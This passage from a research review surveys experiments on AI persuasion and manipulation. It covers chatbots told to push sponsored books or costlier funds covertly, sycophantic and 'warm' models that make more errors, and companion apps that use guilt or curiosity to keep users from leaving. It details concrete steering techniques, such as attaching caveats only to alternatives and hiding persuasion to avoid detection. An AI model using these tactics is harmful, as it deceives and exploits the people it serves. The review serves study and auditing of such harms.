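The effect may be weaker for political convictions than for exercise schedules, since people care more about defending their convictions. It also cannot fully explain why the AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, because participants in those comparisons did not know whether they were talking to a machine. Long, fast messages could have a similar effect in those conversations by leaving people less time to think of objections.

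People who argue back less are thinking less about the message, which suggests that they are persuaded through the peripheral route. Other evidence also suggests this. In the contests with experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. People may have treated the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

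Some findings fit the central route better. The effects of AI persuasion lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders, when they should have faded faster if AI worked by discouraging thought. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that models had more influence on people with a higher need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking. Such people presumably examine arguments more closely and pay less attention to surface signs.

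The routes to persuasion are therefore hard to separate. This is probably because people consider what the AI tells them but cannot check a stream of unfamiliar facts during a conversation, so they may reason sensibly from unverified claims. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of claims constant and varying their quality. Good claims should persuade much more than poor ones if people follow the arguments, but only slightly more if people mostly count the claims.

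### What trust contributes

Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how much people's beliefs about conspiracy theories changed. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. Political views and age made no reliable difference. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* also found that people with more trust in language models were easier to influence. Neither study experimentally varied people's trust, so another trait of trusting people could explain the pattern.

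Trust did little to protect people from false conclusions. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a theory, which was usually false, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. Participants also found the AI that promoted the theory less adversarial and thought its arguments were better. They had chosen theories they found partly believable, so this AI was agreeing with their suspicions, and they liked being agreed with, as with flattery.

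Noticing an error makes people more careful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten quiz questions for money, each with two possible answers. A partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person paid for success. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right, while those paired with Claude got 55.1% right on the questions where it tried to mislead them.

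Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' influence stayed the same. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same comparison for human persuaders showed no real drop, so the drop for Claude cannot be explained simply by well-informed people catching more errors and following less advice.

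People became harder to mislead, while their willingness to accept Claude's correct answers did not clearly change, which looks like trust calibration. But they could learn only because they already knew some of the answers, and chatbot users often do not.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by using words of extreme certainty, such as "completely". In the later contests with experts, the AIs used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did and still won. A confident tone may have helped in the quiz, but it doesn't explain the AIs' advantage in general.

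### The dispute over effects outside experiments

In all these experiments, researchers recruited people and had them talk to a persuader. The conversations in the contests with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would give a campaign message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

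Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. Even if a fifth of them changed their minds, a campaign would gain about 15 supporters.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that if these models were as persuasive outside experiments as inside them, their effects should be visible, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. He finds no evidence of such effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that AIs probably do not yet outperform professionals outside the lab.

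The lack of documented effects is good evidence against mass conversion by chatbot, but much weaker evidence against small effects. If an AI moved a few thousand voters by two points, researchers could not easily separate that shift from the effects of advertising, news and conversations with friends.

One reply to the sceptics is that AI has changed what people do as well as what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with an AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these people were in an experiment, so the result does not solve the problem of attention.

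The same experiments found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A conversation may therefore change people's opinions much more than their behaviour, or the other way round. This makes it risky to predict votes or purchases from the many studies that measured only opinions.

Another reply is that some of the change lasts. In September 2026, the researchers who had run the contests with experts asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had changed their answers only to be polite to the researchers would have had little reason to maintain even a small change for so long. But most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded, and its effect on donations had disappeared by the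 time the researchers offered participants a new bonus to give away.

There is little evidence so far that repeated conversations maintain or add to such a small effect. Claude's influence declined over ten quiz questions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to a model's arguments. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

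The objection that chatbots can only persuade people who pay attention to them is strongest for political campaigns, which have to approach people who are busy with other things. It is weaker when people start the conversation themselves, as hundreds of millions do with chatbots every week. A shopper who asks a bookshop's chatbot for a novel is already paying attention, so the shop only has to influence which one she buys.

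## How a chatbot with a hidden sales goal steers choices

A shop can put a product at the top of its search results, and a brand can pay for an advertisement next to them. Both are separate items that a shopper can scroll past, hide with an ad blocker or learn to recognise, although Salvi and colleagues point out that many people struggle to recognise advertisements even there. In a conversation with a chatbot there may be no separate item to recognise, because the same model answers the shopper's questions, chooses which books to mention and describes them. If it calls one novel gripping and another a little slow, the shopper cannot tell whether it is describing the books or trying to sell one of them.

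A chatbot also has ways of selling that an advertisement or a ranked list lacks. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) point out that it can ask about a customer's tastes, tailor its arguments to the answers, and try a new argument when she hesitates. It can also make her want something she did not want before. In one of their examples, a customer asks for help with a weekend trip close to home. The chatbot mentions the unpredictable weather, suggests places with steadier weather a short flight away, and sends her to an affiliated travel agent. A good human salesperson does the same things, but customers usually know that a salesperson works for the shop, and no salesperson can talk to millions of them at once.

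### The bookshop experiments

Salvi and colleagues measured how much a shop can gain from this. Their US-based participants chose from 5,495 popular books with an average Kindle price of $7.40 and expected to receive the one they picked. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Each catalogue search by a chatbot returned five books, and the researchers' software marked one of them at random as sponsored.

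Because of this random choice, the sponsored books were on average no better and no closer to a participant's taste than the others. People whom nobody steered would therefore pick one about 20% of the time. The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** a search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat with placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the catalogue's own words.
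- **Chat with persuasion:** the researchers also told the model to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with labels:** participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

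| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The shop's instruction to persuade people mattered far more than the chat format. Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised it by another 34.4 points. There were no reliable differences between the five models, but only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the study could have missed a difference of ten points.

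### Noticing the steering

When the chatbot used persuasion without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported a bias. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so those who noticed the steering usually also knew what the chatbot was promoting.

But noticing may not protect people much. In January 2024, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom spend ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then say which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers had told the assistant to favour one of the novels without lying. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured it. This figure compares two groups steered in opposite directions, so the average effect compared with a neutral assistant would be about half that, or 18 percentage points.

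About 61% of participants correctly said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these people knew which novel it had favoured. The steering still changed their choices, though perhaps somewhat less than the choices of people who had not noticed. One possible reason is that the assistant was their main source of information. Someone who realises that it has exaggerated one novel's strengths still doesn't know which of the other's strengths it left out.

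Far more people noticed the steering than in the bookshop experiments. Werner and colleagues had told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and had offered them £2 for correct answers about the steering. Favouritism is also easier to see with two novels than with a catalogue. Customers at home get no such warning or reward, so the lower figure from the bookshop is probably the better guide to ordinary shopping.

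### Why the "Sponsored" labels failed

Shops and search engines usually label paid promotion. Before their second experiment, Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels and a warning would make the chatbot less persuasive. With both, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Labels may still have some effect, since with about 400 people in each group, the data are compatible with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly less secure because the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point fall would have left almost half the participants choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the share expected without any steering.

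The chatbot promoted sponsored books with nearly the same techniques whether or not they were labeled, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored but did not take this into account when judging the chatbot's advice. The label's position may have contributed to this, since only the promoted book was labeled, while the chatbot did part of its steering in the descriptions of the other books.

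The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who had seen labels on the promoted books. Some may have noticed the labels but not thought of open promotion as "bias", so the score probably understates how many people knew which books the shop was promoting. This makes it more striking that so many chose those books anyway.

Concealing the persuasion reduced the chatbot's effect from about 41 to 21 percentage points above the 20% baseline. It also cut the detection score by about half. A shop worried about its reputation might accept the weaker effect in exchange for less detection.

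### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. They had three newer models classify the descriptions and counted a technique only when all three agreed.

When the chatbots used persuasion without labels or concealment, they gave sponsored books superlatives and emotional praise 96 points more often than other books. They also more often connected sponsored books with the customer's tastes (by 65 points), made flattering claims that the catalogue could not confirm (43 points) and mentioned the books' popularity as a reason to read them (33 points). Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points. The chatbots added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were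 67 words longer on average.

How the model treated the unsponsored books best predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats only to unsponsored books than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for references to the customer's tastes. Praise did not predict choices, but almost every conversation contained it, so we can infer little about whether it works.

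The models chose these techniques in response to each customer, so the figures don't establish cause and effect. For example, a hesitant customer may prompt more warnings about other books and also be easier to steer. If the pattern is causal, a shopper who watches only for exaggerated praise will miss much of the steering. A chatbot can describe every sponsored book fairly and still mislead her by saying little about the alternatives. Chatbots can similarly promote conspiracy theories with true statements.

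### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference among the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, because people who had chosen their book reluctantly would have taken the dollar more often.

The result suggests that people the chatbot had steered liked their books about as much as other participants liked theirs. But about two thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically costs several times as much, so most cannot have cared much about their choice. People may be harder to steer when they want something badly or pay for it themselves.

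The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone decide again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search version, which could be chance, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement, and by about 5 points in each of the three versions with persuasion. Salvi and colleagues call these effects modest. But only about a third of participants had kept their book before the reveal, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

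The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels. If the labels had made the persuasion clear, these people should have learned little from the later explanation. But the explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, and that description alone may have put some people off their books.

### When the promoted option is worse

The bookshop experiments do not show whether a chatbot can steer people towards something worse, because nobody can say that a sponsored novel was the wrong choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed hypothetical financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Some talked to a neutral adviser, some to one with a hidden goal, and a third group to one with the hidden goal and a set of established psychological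 tactics.

The researchers recorded whether participants rated the option that served the hidden goal above the best option. They report the results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The hidden goal alone multiplied these odds by 5.24 in financial decisions and 5.52 in emotional ones. For example, if 10% of people with a neutral adviser preferred the worse financial option, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 5.24 would raise the share to about 37%.

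Adding the psychological tactics gave figures of 7.96 and 5.71, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics made the adviser more effective overall. An operator may therefore only need to state the goal in an instruction, without any expertise in psychology.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a larger experiment with real money and a choice with a provably right answer. Participants playing investors decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

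For an investor who paid in 45 units each time, the first fund left (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units per payment before any gains or losses, and the second left (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. Market returns changed both amounts by the same factor, so the first fund was better for her whatever happened. For payments of 67 units or more, the second fund was better.

Among investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Those who received advice talked to either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or another participant who earned a commission for selling a particular fund. The researchers randomly chose which fund each adviser promoted.

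| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser without professional training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot's bad advice came from its instructions rather than poor arithmetic, since the same model was right in 99% of tests when the researchers asked it which fund was better. The human advisers also steered people, but less strongly. In a smaller group, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's level of influence but did not match it.

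Disclosure failed here too. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but they followed the chatbot as readily as investors who had heard nothing about a bank. Investors were not told which fund earned the bonus, so they could not tell which way the advice might be biased. They still had a reason to check it, and they could have done so by comparing the two fees.

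The participants had little money at stake, however. Under the experiment's payment rule, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about six pence on average. People choosing a pension might check more carefully, although Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that real investors also buy funds with needlessly high fees.

### Advertising in commercial chatbots in late 2026

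The experiments show what a business could do with current models, but OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, describes a more limited form of advertising. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some American adults on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. ChatGPT then had over 1.2 billion users a week, though only those on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan may see advertisements.

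According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a labelled advertisement may appear below an answer. Separate software selects it using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and stored memories. Advertisers cannot change the answers, and the model cannot see the advertisement unless the user shares it. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, or show them to users it identifies as under 18. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced another format in October, with pictures that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

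If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, the model does not argue for advertised products, so its advertisements are more like placement on a search page than the persuasion in the bookshop experiments. The 61.2% figure therefore doesn't apply to these advertisements. None of the five versions tested a labelled advertisement below an independent answer. OpenAI also matches advertisements to the conversation, whereas Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random, so ChatGPT's advertisements could attract more interest than simple placement did in the experiment.

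Critics doubt that the separation will last. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether ChatGPT's answers favour a product, and that advertisers will want to be part of the answer instead of appearing in a box. Users cannot check this, but that is not evidence that the answers are biased. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this evidence is also limited. Most participants in the bookshop experiments did not notice the steering, so trust could stay the same even if the answers were biased. Independent audits of the models' instructions and behaviour, which Salvi and colleagues recommend, would provide better evidence.

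Google appears to be preparing something similar. It has already tested advertisements in its search engine's AI Mode. According to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), a Google DeepMind job listing describes using several messages in a conversation to match users of the Gemini chatbot with advertisements. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) attributes the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business. The listing shows that Google intends to develop such advertisements, but not whether it will keep them separate from Gemini's answers.

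OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT, not the shopping assistants of operators such as the bookshop.

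## Designs that build trust in order to exploit it

A chatbot with a hidden sales goal can steer a customer within minutes. A business that needs her to come back, such as a subscription app, also has a reason to build her trust over weeks. It can do this honestly. If a bookshop made its chatbot's descriptions more accurate, her trust would rise because the chatbot deserved more of it. But the shop could also have the chatbot praise her taste in novels, which might raise her trust even though the recommendations were no better.

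Praise used this way is manipulative trust-building, a design that raises trust without raising trustworthiness and then benefits from the difference. The benefit may be a sale, but it is often more use. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with time spent in the app. The definition leaves out intent because training can produce this behavior in a model without anyone intending it.

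### Agreement that feels like good advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. To measure it, Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also described harmful or dishonest actions to the models, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action.

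In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either backed them or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose model backed them rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

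Neither a friendly, humanlike tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI changed how people judged the conflict. People trusted a reply less when they thought a machine had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". These models were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users who wanted an outside opinion mostly heard their own. The developer gains a returning customer, while some of the harm falls on the other person, who doesn't get an apology.

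The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people trusting a model less because it criticised them. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so some people who felt more justified may have had good reason to. Two other experiments avoided this problem by using imagined quarrels in which outsiders had blamed the user. They found larger effects, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

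These results seem to conflict with the University of Florida experiment, in which people became sceptical of a chatbot that complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs. They may have become sceptical because they saw the chatbot change its opinion, which doesn't happen with a model that agrees from the start.

### Warmth that costs accuracy

Developers can also train a model to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models on the results. They then asked the original and the warm versions questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

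The warm versions made more errors, especially when the user sounded sad or had already stated a wrong belief:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

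The increase for questions alone is smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, but still large. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the four question sets.

When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the retraining itself did not cause the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. This matters because operators can easily write such an instruction.

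The experiment did not measure users' trust, and in the studies described earlier warmth did not reliably raise it. But warmth can also make a model less trustworthy, and a user who trusts the warm version as much as the original then trusts it too much. In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed more often with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Together, the two findings suggest that a warm chatbot may be wrong more often and that users may accept its errors more often.

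A developer could release such a model in good faith, because only the smallest warm model did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off from human writing, in which people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and all five models were old by late 2026.

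### Claimed feelings and friendship

A companion app's chatbot may go beyond a warm tone and claim that it missed the user or had a hard day. Such claims build on the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, which Freire and colleagues describe as people reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews surveys in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology in the survey, but less than the loss of a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika's design may explain this difference, but people who want a close relationship are also more likely to choose Replika.

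De Freitas argues that a chatbot's claims of distress make it harder for users to leave. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, but they also want to care for someone who seems to be suffering. If a chatbot comforts a user and also says it will be lonely without her, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and apparently abandoning someone in need. The company then profits from her concern for the chatbot as well as from her loneliness.

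This explanation is plausible but has little direct support so far. It predicts that claims of distress will do more to keep people from leaving as their attachment grows, but this still needs testing. In the experiments on goodbyes described next, guilt did not explain why people stayed, although participants had only just met the chatbot.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They regard some of the replies as a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices against their own interests. To audit six popular apps, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving, 200 times in each app.

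In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate was 59% in PolyBuzz, 57% in Talkie, 31% in Replika, 26.5% in Character.ai and 13.5% in Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and used no emotional manipulation.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or a line from the audit, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

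| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

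The last line worked best, and it worked by making people curious. Enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed. In a follow-up, this line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on a long relationship.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Users repeated that they were leaving in about three quarters of them and responded politely in 43%. One participant offered to talk again that evening after the companion had "grabbed" their arm. By contrast, people showed no measurable politeness to a desktop computer in Heyselaar's replication. People may find it easier to criticise a program on a rating form than to leave a conversation while the program is still talking to them.

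The effect on people's time was small, at most about 80 extra seconds. People practically have to answer "one more thing" with "what is it?", so some of the additional messages mean very little. The participants were also paid and had to wait for the companion's answer before they could leave. The experiments don't show whether real customers stay longer over weeks or get annoyed and delete the app.

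Some tactics could hurt the company that uses them. In another experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy message and 74 after the grabbed arm. The promise of one more thing held people longest, but its average of 43 was not reliably different from that of the neutral farewell. Companies and regulators therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal this tactic.

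The audit does not prove that the companies planned these messages. Character.AI's users create its characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may be staying in role. This explanation is less convincing for text in the app's own menus. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who were deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

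### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Attachment takes time to develop, so a single conversation can't reveal much about it. Researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore ran a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

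The researchers controlled how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to joking, expressing feelings, claiming life experiences and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths, they created five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. This method was more reliable than a written instruction, which a participant could have overridden in conversation.

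At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the cold ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

To track attachment, participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with relationship-seeking models were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, but it rose faster among people with these models. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, even as their sense that the model understood them declined. A month of conversations with a relationship-seeking model made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

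The effects were largest at medium strength, and the most intensely friendly version put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model fell between the trial's default and medium-strength versions.

Gausen (2025) describes the results as addiction-like in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a summary of the institute's research. That is a strong term, because the friendly versions lost only about three points of appeal over the month. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal.

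Looking at participants individually, Kirk and colleagues found that 23% came to want the model more while liking it less, and 45% came to both want and like it more. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, about one more person came to want the model more while liking it less, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. The effect is modest for each person but would add up to a very large number of people across a popular service.

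### How training can produce this without a plan

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. A rater sees two replies to the same message and chooses the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the chosen one. Suppose flattering replies beat plain ones in 55 of every 100 comparisons. Over many thousands of comparisons, this small preference pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company intended it and the raters may not have noticed that they favoured flattery.

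Raters also tend to judge short exchanges. In the trial, a relationship-seeking model had an 11-point lead in the first conversation, so a company that collected ratings only at that stage would overestimate how much its regular customers valued friendliness. Asking raters which reply is more helpful might reduce this problem, since the friendly models had no advantage in helpfulness. It would probably be less effective against sycophancy, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as higher quality.

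Product decisions can have the same effect. If a company tests two versions of an app and keeps the one people use for longer, it may pick the version whose companion always has one more thing to say. The staff who choose it might see only a graph of minutes per user.

Cheng et al. and Kirk et al. suggest that training on short-term approval could explain their findings, but their experiments did not test this. Ibrahim et al. showed that training on approval isn't necessary, since their models became more sycophantic after training on warm replies alone. In practice, there is probably more than one cause.

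Whether a company planned an effect matters less once it knows about it. If it then keeps the feature because it brings in money, it is responsible for the manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues point to OpenAI, which reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will solve the problem, because users prefer the models that flatter them. The OpenAI case suggests that public embarrassment has some influence on companies, at least when the flattery is obvious.

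### Counting manipulation

Audits could compare models before customers use them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, shopping, life decisions, civic questions and unclear rules. Each model played an assistant in a four-turn conversation, with GPT-4o as the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

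Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, clearly above the other nine models. All four are highly capable, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so manipulation does not seem to be an unavoidable result of capability. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common strategies. No model flatly denied an established fact in 13,000 conversations. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were less common than sycophantic feedback, but the simulated user resisted least in the groups of conversations where those two strategies scored highest.

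These scores do not show how often the models manipulate ordinary customers. Each scenario gave the assistant a goal the user could not see, so the benchmark measures how a model behaves when it has such a goal. The judge also read the model's written reasoning, so a plan could raise the score even if the user never saw any sign of it. A simulated user may also give in where a person would not, or the reverse. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to predicting harm. That comparison is still useful to a business choosing a model for its shopping assistant, because the model will have a goal the customer can't see.

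### Telling comfort from capture

Defenders of warm chatbots can reply that comfort is a real benefit. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, the relief recurred each day but did not build up. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had first met face to face.

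Warmth may also keep people using a service that is good for them, such as a wellbeing programme, which can't help anyone who gives up in the first week. In a six-week study, students who used Flourish, a wellness-oriented companion app, had better emotional wellbeing at the end than those who did not get it. The comparison doesn't show that warmth was responsible, since a colder programme might have helped too. But Flourish shows that an app can offer emotional support without pressuring people who want to leave.

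De Freitas proposes asking whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder for her to leave. Companies could test this by running the product with and without the feature. The feature passes if users who have it get more of what they came for, measured weeks later, and can leave as easily as users without it. Many online businesses already run such comparisons, so they would mainly need to change what they measure.

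The promise of "one more thing" fails this test because it kept people in the conversation about six times as long as a neutral farewell without making them enjoy it more. A sycophantic adviser fails when a user wants an outside opinion on a quarrel, even if she likes the answer. Warmth in a companion app could pass if it relieves loneliness and the app lets people leave when they say goodbye. The relationship-seeking models in the trial are harder to judge because they briefly improved people's mood, which may be all some users want, but brought no lasting benefit and made the end of a conversation sadder.

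Attachment to a chatbot may also make a user judge it more kindly, so her later opinion can't settle such cases by itself. The test needs measures that don't depend on her approval, such as the accuracy of the answers she received or how much time she spends with other people.

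## What helps users judge when to trust a system

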